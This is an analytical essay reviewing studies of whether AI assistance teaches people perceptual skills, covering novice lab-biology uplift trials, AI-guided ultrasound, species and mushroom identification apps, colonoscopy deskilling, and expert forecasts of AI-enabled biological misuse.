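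Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. As a rough estimate of the possible effect, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people (32% of the group) would have completed the cloning task instead of 12 (16%). The true figure would probably be lower, because people who had trouble with the plan may also have had more trouble at the bench.

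The reanalysis weakens the argument that the trial revealed a barrier of tacit knowledge, but it does not show that a model can pass such knowledge on. A better answer to a computational question helps a novice as a better recipe would, and she may still see and handle her materials no better than before.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned five to a group with internet access and five to a group that also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, and anyone who failed could try once more.

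| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but with so few people this is weak evidence that the AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance would put the AI group at least this far ahead on the first attempt about 26% of the time, and on the confirmed product 50% of the time. A specialist also offered help to people who were stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. The researchers present the work as a pilot and do not claim to have measured how much the AI helped, if at all.

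Their early runs are more informative about perception. Volunteers in them used a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera, listen and speak. The researchers expected untrained people to prefer this to text, but volunteers found it distracting. Some disliked the voice or the frequent interruptions, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. The volunteers generally ended up following written instructions.

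The model also gave poor guidance on equipment, often with instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. A novice does not know whether the instructions are wrong or she has missed the button, whereas someone who knows the machine can dismiss them at once. For the trial itself, the researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the problem, although participants complained that its answers were too long.

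The pilot's results come from novices who typed questions and read answers, as did most novices in the experiments on written feedback. The camera runs had no comparison group and used a system that is now old. They are a reason to test tutors that can see, because a model watching the bench may still describe a typical bench rather than the one in front of it.

### Novices at a computer

Models helped novices far more when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for some problems. People worked either with the internet alone or with several models from roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

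The study's summary states that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times, so novices with models still got most of the problems wrong. The odds ratio is larger because odds compare right answers with wrong ones. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives about 18 to 82.

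Novices with AI models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores for comparison. The experts could use the internet but not AI models, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one of the three, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without.

On many of the tests, though, the models scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices were therefore missing correct answers that the models could have given them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices trusted the models too little, which may be right for these tests. But telling novices to trust models more would be poor general advice, because a novice who accepts everything will also accept the models' mistakes.

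Novices were overconfident with and without AI. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it scored about 35%.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's in one respect. Ten participants without a scientific background did most of the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without the models instead of being assigned at random. Alternating has the advantage of comparing each person with herself, but anything she learned from a model in one task could help her in the next one without it, which would make the models look less useful than they were. The researchers could have learned something about teaching by studying this carry-over, but they measured performance only on the task at hand.

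The pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task was a risk ratio of 1.4, compared with about 3.5 for accuracy on the computer problems, even though people in both studies had access to several of the same models. A novice can simply copy a model's answer to a computer problem, but in the laboratory she has to act on it, notice whether the action worked and decide what to do next. This explanation fits both results, but the studies also differed in their tasks, scoring and time allowed, and the cloning notebooks show that bad answers contributed to the trouble in the laboratory.

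### A trial of the eye alone

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people's full attention for more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models during it. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. By then, OpenAI's test of routine tasks had found that models were better at reading raw laboratory results, so the results from mid-2025 probably understate how much a model could now help a novice.

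Repeating the trial with newer models would update the estimate of how much AI improves novices' performance, but would not show whether they had learned perceptual skills, because the AI group had the models until the end. To measure learning, a trial needs an unaided test on new images after the AI help has ended.

Such a trial could test whether beginners can learn to tell apart two garden birds, the Downy and the Hairy Woodpecker. They would first try to name the species in 40 photographs, then be randomly assigned to spend an hour with either a multimodal model or the ordinary internet, including bird guides, quizzes and videos. Afterwards, everyone would name the birds in 40 new photographs without help, and do the same with another 40 a week later. Finally, the AI group would name the birds in one more set while using the model.

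The scores below are invented, but they show how the extra test would separate possibilities that an ordinary uplift trial cannot.

| What the model did | AI group, model on | AI group, model off | Internet group, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the difference | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| Named the birds but taught little | 95% | 60% | 75% |
| Explained about as well as a bird guide | 78% | 75% | 75% |

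A trial that tested the AI group only with access to the model would find the same 95% in the first two cases. Without the model, the beginners do much better than the internet group in one case but worse in the other, perhaps because in that case they spent the hour collecting answers instead of comparing bills.

A third group could practise on labelled photographs for an hour, with immediate correction but no explanation. If this group did as well as the group using the model, the model's explanations would have added little to plain practice. If it did worse, the novices using the model would have learned something from the conversation that examples alone did not teach, as people seem to have done from the written comparisons of bumblebees.

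This trial would also need fewer people for the same power, because each person gets a score out of 40 instead of a pass or a fail. The number needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × *s*² / *d*²,

where *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation) and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The two numbers in brackets correspond to the standards of the Active Site trial, a 5% risk of a false alarm in one direction and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. If scores have a spread of 12 percentage points, 25 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and 99 are enough to detect a difference of 5. Active Site needed 75 per group even to detect the large effect it had assumed.

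Identifying birds in photographs is easier to study than skills that also involve handling, and a good result with birds would not necessarily apply to those skills. But researchers could easily add the same kind of test to a laboratory trial. On the last day, participants in both groups would judge, without help, which cultures were healthy from photographs of harmless cultures they had never seen.

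Such trials would need a reliable answer key, which is harder to get for cells than for woodpeckers, as the stem cell specialists' disagreements showed. Researchers could use only pictures on which specialists agree, but that would exclude the difficult cases, where experience should matter most. Recording what later happened to each culture would give an answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

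## AI that judges for its users, and what it means for forecasts of benefit

In the invented woodpecker trial, a model that named the birds but taught little still let its users reach 95% accuracy while it was switched on. Many developers of AI tools aim for that result. Their tools analyze a picture, or help someone take one, and the user acts on the answer. Few of these tools were trained on text, but they show what people gain when a machine makes perceptual judgments for them, and what may happen to their own skill.

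### Heart scans by untrained staff

To scan a heart with ultrasound, the operator presses a probe against the patient's chest and tilts and turns it until a standard view appears. A beginner often cannot tell which way to move the probe or whether the picture is good enough. Guidance software makes both judgements. It shows on screen how to move the probe, and some versions record a clip automatically when the view is right.

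In 2021, Narang and colleagues reported an early success in which eight nurses used such software to scan 240 patients. According to *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, doctors could judge the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, from 98.8% of the scans and the size of the right ventricle from 92.5%. The nurses made all of these scans with the software on.

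In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested a newer program. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned 240 patients with the program, and experts scanned the same patients without it. Five cardiologists, who did not know who had made each scan, judged all the nurses' scans good enough to assess four basic things, including the size of the left ventricle and whether there was fluid around the heart. The nurses did less well with the large vein that brings blood up from the lower body, getting a usable view of it in 78% of patients, compared with 98% for the experts.

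The program's judgement of when to record seems to have mattered a lot. Of the clips it recorded automatically, 99.7% were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5% of those nurses recorded manually. This comparison exaggerates the nurses' weakness if they mostly recorded manually when the program had failed to find a good view. Trost and colleagues, some of whom work for the program's maker, did not test the nurses without the program.

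Results can be much worse in ordinary practice. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in rural and remote Australia that used software from the same company as Narang's. Ten people, mostly nurses, trained for about a day and then scanned 181 patients. They got usable pictures from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients, from near the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both positions in only 45%.

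Users' later scans in the Australian study were better than their first ten, but this may be because the better users did more of the later scans rather than because of learning. Some users did far more scans than others, and when the researchers allowed for differences between users, the number of scans no longer predicted quality.

Guidance can also fail to help beginners. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 14 novices and 10 doctors with more experience recorded one difficult view of the heart with and without AI. The novices typically took 136 seconds with AI and 75 seconds without it, and their pictures were no better. The experienced doctors found the correct viewing angle in 60% of attempts with AI and 37% without. Lenning and colleagues suspect that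 the novices lacked the hand control to follow the advice. The novices had only 20 minutes of teaching, and the experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Tests with the guidance switched off

A few ultrasound trials have come closer to measuring what people learned. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) gave 38 junior doctors at Stanford a portable scanner for two weeks. A randomly chosen half had guidance software on theirs. Before and after the two weeks, everyone took a test on the same volunteer patient. The tests used another company's scanner, so the doctors presumably worked without the guidance software, which belonged to the practice scanner.

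The doctors who had practised with guidance recorded five views in about two and a half minutes, compared with almost four and a half for the others, although the groups had started at similar speeds. The guided doctors' pictures were also better, with a median score of 15 out of 25 compared with 11. Doctors in both groups had used the scanner only about five times each. The test shows that the guided doctors had learned something about finding the views on one patient, but not that they could find them on patients who are harder to scan. Five of the 38 doctors did not take the final test.

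Lenning and colleagues describe two earlier trials that tested people without AI after they had practised with it. In one, the AI group practised more, a weakness shared by many comparisons of teaching methods. In the other, Lau, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, medical students spent an hour learning either with AI or from teachers. The AI group's pictures were about as good as the other group's, and the groups were equally fast both at first and three months later. This is a better test of lasting skill than most in this field because it was unaided and delayed.

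Surgical guidance can work in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026) describes trainees who practised stitching kidney tissue with a surgical robot. Some of them had a display showing the path an expert's instruments would take, and this group stayed ahead of the other trainees in three later sessions without the display.

Perhaps these tools teach because they leave part of the work to the user. An arrow shows the doctor which way to turn the probe, but she has to turn it herself, and with every movement she feels what her hand is doing and immediately sees the picture change. A program that moved the probe for her would give her the same picture but much less practice.

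### Apps that name plants and animals

Studies of identification apps usually test the app without the user. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (2026) compared iNaturalist and Flora Incognita, two apps that identify plants from photographs, for use in surveys in Alberta, Canada. The researchers counted only each app's first suggestion because they assumed field technicians would be ill-equipped to choose a less likely one.

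This assumption matters because of how the apps present uncertain identifications. Flora Incognita gives no name if its confidence score is below 0.2, and gives more than one name if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. A botanist can use a short list to decide which leaf or flower to examine next, but a beginner may notice only which name is at the top.

*What plant is that?* (2020), a test of apps on British plants, concluded that the better apps would be very valuable to beginners but that their suggestions still needed independent confirmation. It also suggested that the apps might stimulate interest in plants, but raised the concern that their ease of use could be a disincentive. The accuracy figures are out of date by now, but the question of how the apps affect motivation is still relevant, and scoring their answers can't settle it.

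The Cornell Lab's view that its bird app Merlin is educational also needs testing, by having users identify birds without help. For example, a randomised study could compare how well people do this after a season of using Merlin or a printed guide.

### Mushrooms and verdicts that users cannot check

Trusting a wrong identification is more dangerous for a forager than for a birdwatcher, because the forager may eat the misidentified specimen. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) tested three apps on 78 mushrooms. The best app, Picture Mushroom, identified about half of them correctly, and the other two, Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist, about a third. The three apps correctly identified 30% to 44% of the poisonous mushrooms.

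Apps have had similar trouble identifying poisonous plants. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* (2023) cites an experiment in which PlantNet identified eight of 17 toxic species and PlantSnap identified one. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026) still describes mushroom apps as too inaccurate for safe use, and reports that ANSES, the French food safety agency, advises against eating mushrooms identified only with an app.

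These figures should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026, which may be considerably better or worse at identifying mushrooms than specialised apps from 2023. Chatbots need their own tests on photographs of wild specimens that an expert has identified by examining the mushroom itself. They also explain their answers, and a convincing explanation may reassure a beginner who cannot see whether it fits the mushroom.

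Even a very accurate app would leave some risk. Suppose an app is right about 95% of edible mushrooms and 95% of poisonous ones, and 5% of the mushrooms people find are poisonous. In 10,000 finds, it would give the following verdicts.

| | App's verdict: edible | App's verdict: poisonous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible mushrooms | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 25 | 475 | 500 |
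| Total | 9,050 | 950 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,050 "edible" verdicts, 25 are wrong, or one in 362. That is far lower than the 5% chance that a random find is poisonous. But if the mistakes are independent, someone who eats 100 finds that the app called edible has about a 24% chance of eating at least one poisonous one. If the app recognized only half of the poisonous mushrooms, about one "edible" verdict in 37 would be wrong.

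Half of the "poisonous" verdicts are wrong as well, but the forager loses only a meal each time. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference in harm. A developer could make an app safer by having it label a mushroom edible only when it is almost certain, but the app would then reject many more good ones.

An expert using the app could inspect the mushroom and overrule some of the 25 dangerous verdicts. A beginner can't tell when the app is wrong, because the screen shows the same word either way. She could also follow it safely for dozens of meals, gaining false confidence with each one. The mistakes would probably cluster among species that look alike, so foragers could face a much higher risk than average where such a species is common.

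The same arithmetic applies to a scan or a skin lesion, but a clinic can have a specialist review doubtful cases and take responsibility for the result. The forager alone at home has nobody to do this, so she bears the whole risk of a judgement she cannot check.

### Colonoscopists after exposure to AI

People who rely on a tool might lose some of the skill they already have, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

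*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after the arrival of such a program. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of almost 28 years. After the program arrived, they worked with it on some days and without it on others, and the study focused on the examinations without it.

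In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients examined with the program off (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, however, and something besides AI may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), raised the possibility that the extra work caused the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find. If busy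 doctors hurried, they would have missed more adenomas with or without AI.

The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The researchers could adjust for this only roughly, because they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The decline was also largest at the centre that had started with the highest detection rate, so some of the decline there could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

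One of the study's results makes a change in patients seem more likely. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall both with and without AI, as it did. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

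The researchers called for randomised trials and later described the work as meant to generate hypotheses. Their findings are a reason to check for deskilling, but are too weak to establish how large the effect is or whether AI caused it.

### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the same kind of skill in a different way. It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

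| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their odds of finding a growth were almost the same as at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept more than half of the gain, but this is misleading because doctors who found few growths did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results did not change reliably in any phase.

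So the trial found little sign that these doctors gained or lost much skill, though it could have missed a small effect in either direction. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last. If practice alone would have improved their work, AI might have cancelled some of that improvement.

When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may therefore be temporary. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may look less actively for a while without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. In an experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when AI was marking growths.

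In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention. With AI looking for growths, doctors could concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They propose regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

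*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, reports a better result for call-centre workers. It covers more than 5,000 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat. A language model suggested replies, and agents with access to it solved about 15% more problems per hour. When software failures stopped the suggestions, agents who had been using them still worked faster than they had before they got the software. This lasting gain was largest among those who had followed the suggestions most closely.

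The agents' skill was verbal, though. The model showed them complete replies that they could remember and reuse, much as novice tutors could immediately start writing "Good try". A box around an adenoma shows a doctor where it is but not how to find the next one. The program also marks growths as soon as they appear, so she has little time to guess first and learn from the correction.

### Benefits that need the skill and benefits that don't

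Leaders of AI companies expect enormous benefits for science and medicine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research into five to ten, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). Some of the predicted benefits depend more than others on people acquiring perceptual skills.

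| Expected benefit | Aided performance is enough when | Somebody needs the skill when |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to diagnosis | a nurse records a scan with guidance and a specialist reads it | the guidance fails, or nobody is available to check a doubtful result |
| Relief for the shortage of taxonomists | volunteers record common species that an app knows well | a specimen is rare, new to science or easily confused with another |
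| Faster training of laboratory staff | a technician follows a model's advice on a routine task | the problem is one that the model cannot see or has not met before |

Of the forecast benefits, wider access to diagnosis has the best support, and most of it requires only that users perform well with the AI's help. Besides the heart studies, *Advances in bedside imaging* describes a multi-centre study in which health workers with AI support produced lung scans of about the same diagnostic quality as experts' scans. The Australian results are a better guide than those from large hospitals to what a remote clinic should expect at first. Wright and colleagues consider their success rate more suitable for occasional use when no trained sonographer is available than for routinely replacing one.

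There are too few taxonomists, the biologists who describe and classify species, to examine everything that surveys collect. An app can identify common species for them without teaching anyone to do it. But a model trained on photographs of known species has no examples of undescribed ones, so someone still has to notice when a specimen fits none of the names the app suggests. Apps could even give taxonomists more work, since more people photographing more specimens will produce more doubtful cases.

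Forecasts of faster training depend most on people learning the skills themselves. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the years it takes to train an independent scientist among the limits on the pace of research. A model that only gives advice at the bench would not shorten those years, though it might let a trainee do useful work sooner. The quicker success at cell culture in the Active Site trial is evidence only about work done with a model's help.

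So far, AI has helped scientists more with ideas than with experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, based on a survey of 637 scientists and an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. About 44% of the scientists said the main obstacle in their research had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

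The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. The queue for the laboratory could also grow even if AI helps there. If AI speeds up reading and planning threefold but bench work by only a fifth, bench work becomes the bottleneck. Much of the delay also has causes other than a lack of perceptual skill, since cells take time to grow and equipment is expensive. Teaching perceptual skills faster would therefore remove only one of several obstacles.

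Scientists also have to check what AI gives them. Of those who saved time by using it, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the output is a judgement about an image, only someone who can read the image can check it.

### Who will check the machines

The guidance software in the Stanford trial learned from more than 50,000 heart scans that cardiologists and experienced sonographers had labelled. Developers will need new labels when scanners change or when the software is used on patients unlike those in its training scans. The experts who provide these labels usually learned by doing the work that AI is taking over. If hospitals train fewer people because AI does the routine scans, they may later lack experts who could notice when the AI starts making mistakes.

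Trainees are a particular worry because they may never develop the skill. In a letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov fear that users of AI will look for the program's marks instead of for growths. They recommend that trainees work some sessions without AI. The Norwegian trial gives little sign that AI harms beginners, but all of its doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it started, so it cannot show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

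An optimist could reply that AI will free time that experts can spend teaching. AI could also do some of the teaching. In Lau and colleagues' trial, an hour with AI was about as good as an hour with teachers. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a trial with 12 junior radiologists. Afterwards, those who had learned with a diagnostic program scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. The trial was too small to distinguish between the first two scores. In the brain-surgery simulator, students did best when a human expert taught them using the AI's measurements, which is a good way for experts to use the time AI frees.

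But employers decide how to use the time saved. When the suspension of screening gave Polish centres more capacity, they used it to treat more patients, which was reasonable with people waiting. Routine work has also funded much of the training in the past, because a junior sonographer's scans are useful to the hospital while she learns. Once a machine can do the easy cases cheaply, the hospital gets no immediate return from paying for her practice, and she may later leave for a hospital that didn't pay for it.

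Nobody needs to preserve every skill that a machine can replace. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators, which most people trust without being able to do the same sums quickly by hand. But anyone can check a calculator with another calculator or with pencil and paper, while two image programs trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake. A smaller number of experts might be enough to catch such mistakes if they regularly judged a random sample of cases before seeing the machine's answer. This would keep them in practice and show how often the machine was wrong and whether their own skill was declining.

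## Forecasts of biological misuse and the tacit-knowledge argument

Many analysts of biological weapons have counted on a shortage of trained people as a protection. They argue that nobody can make such a weapon from written instructions alone, because the work also takes skills that people learn by practising beside others who have them. Forecasts of misuse therefore depend partly on whether a model can teach these skills or only describe them. The argument is older than today's AI and rests mostly on histories of weapons programmes.

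### What the weapons programmes show

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb designers depend on knowledge that exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If design work stopped and no new generation learned these skills, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and building them again would be partly like inventing them.

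In their summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The story shows that the work was much larger than expected, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have written the work down.

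Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case about biological weapons in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compared the American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and interviewed scientists who had worked in the two largest. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews and summarises the book. All five programmes achieved less than their resources might have suggested, which she blames largely on how they created and passed on knowledge. Rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet staff to fake results. Repeated reorganisation and poor coordination held back the Americans. Iraq replaced capable scientists with party loyalists.

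One of her examples comes from the American nuclear programme. Many specialists retired after the Cold War, and when the government later tried to reproduce a foam used in Trident missile warheads, it ran into delays and rising costs. This is good evidence that an organisation can lose the know-how to make something it has made before.

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticised analysts who consider technical factors but ignore the social conditions in which people use the technology. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a weapon without the staff's accumulated experience.

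These histories show that documents and equipment do not guarantee success, but they are much weaker evidence of which missing ingredient caused a failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses about eight factors, such as management style, foreign help and economic circumstances, to explain five programmes, and in most of the programmes several factors went wrong together. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that she never defines success, so readers cannot tell how reliably the barriers would stop anyone. A programme that falls short of its military leaders' expectations may still be deadly. Hymans cites a 1979 leak from a Soviet plant that might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wonders how such a troubled programme produced anything useful, and concludes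 that it is a poor test of what a better-run one could do.

The histories are also much more about organisations than about perception. Nobody measured whether the staff could judge a specimen by eye or touch, and a programme whose staff had that skill might still have failed because they were afraid to report bad results. In Collins's terms, most of the missing knowledge was relational or collective. A small group would avoid the bureaucracy that hampered the Soviet programme, but it would also lack the colleagues Soviet scientists learned from.

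All five programmes came before language models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). That was true of the novices whom early models misled about DNA, but the claim is about the quality of the tools, which have changed a great deal since January 2024.

### Routine skill and expert judgement

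In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio disputed the idea of a single tacit-knowledge barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together routine laboratory skills, which many students acquire, and expert judgement, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that treating the two as one barrier makes the routine skills look just as hard and leads security policy to rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard.

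Chick sexing shows the same mixture within a single skill, since it takes months or years to learn depending on the standard required. Arguments about tacit knowledge are hard to test without a stated standard.

Jia and colleagues argue that routine skills are within reach because many people have them, including the 131,500 people who earned American degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. But most of those graduates learned in teaching laboratories, where instructors showed them what to do and corrected them. The figure shows that ordinary people can learn the skills, but it is much weaker evidence that they can learn them without a teacher. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, because more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded in growing cells.

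Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight and may create a false sense of security. They argue that models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. Their evidence comes from past cases and from conversations with three models released in 2024, so it bears on what a model can describe. They did not observe people trying to use the advice. The laboratory trial set out to test whether a novice could act on it.

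### What forecasters expected of the Active Site trial

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks with the assumptions of the trial's planners, given in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and with the results.

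| | Internet only | With AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. There were only 17 of them, so this may be chance. It would also fit Polanyi's view that skilled people are unaware of much of what they rely on, since experts who have forgotten what beginners lack will expect too much of them.

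The result refutes some of these forecasts but not others. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the tasks, about 21 of the 77 people in that group should have done so. Only four did, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The forecast of 12% for the internet group is consistent with the result, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 15%.

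The forecasters' belief that AI would roughly double the success rate is also consistent with the trial's results. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. The trial is more informative about the change in percentage points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, so the 15-point gain that the median forecasts implied is very unlikely.

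The results should have only moderately changed the view of someone who had thought "AI makes no difference" and "AI doubles the success rate" equally likely. If AI makes no difference, the best-fitting success rate is 5.9% in both groups. If AI doubles it, the best fit is 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it. The results are about 2.6 times as probable on the first assumption as on the second, which would raise their confidence that AI made no difference from 50% to about 72%. The AI group's better results at cell culture and at most intermediate steps should then bring that confidence part of the way back toward 50%.

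The forecasters updated cautiously too. Parry and colleagues had asked them how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A quarter of the forecasters had first answered 0.005% or lower and another quarter 1% or higher, so the change in the median was much smaller than the differences between forecasters.

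### Why the trial says little about late 2026

Active Site calls the trial a snapshot, and the trial's report warns against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The reanalysis of participants' notebooks found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled novices' plans.

When Parry and colleagues asked about repeat trials, the median forecast for novices with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low. Of the 12 people with AI who completed the cloning task, four also completed all the core tasks. If better plans raised the 12 to about 25, as the rough estimate from the notebooks suggested, and a third of them again completed all the core tasks, the success rate would already be about 11%. That calculation is optimistic, because people with newly corrected plans may not work as well at the bench as the original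 12. But it includes a known change in the models, while the 7% forecast stays close to the last result.

Forecasters in an earlier survey underestimated how quickly models would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

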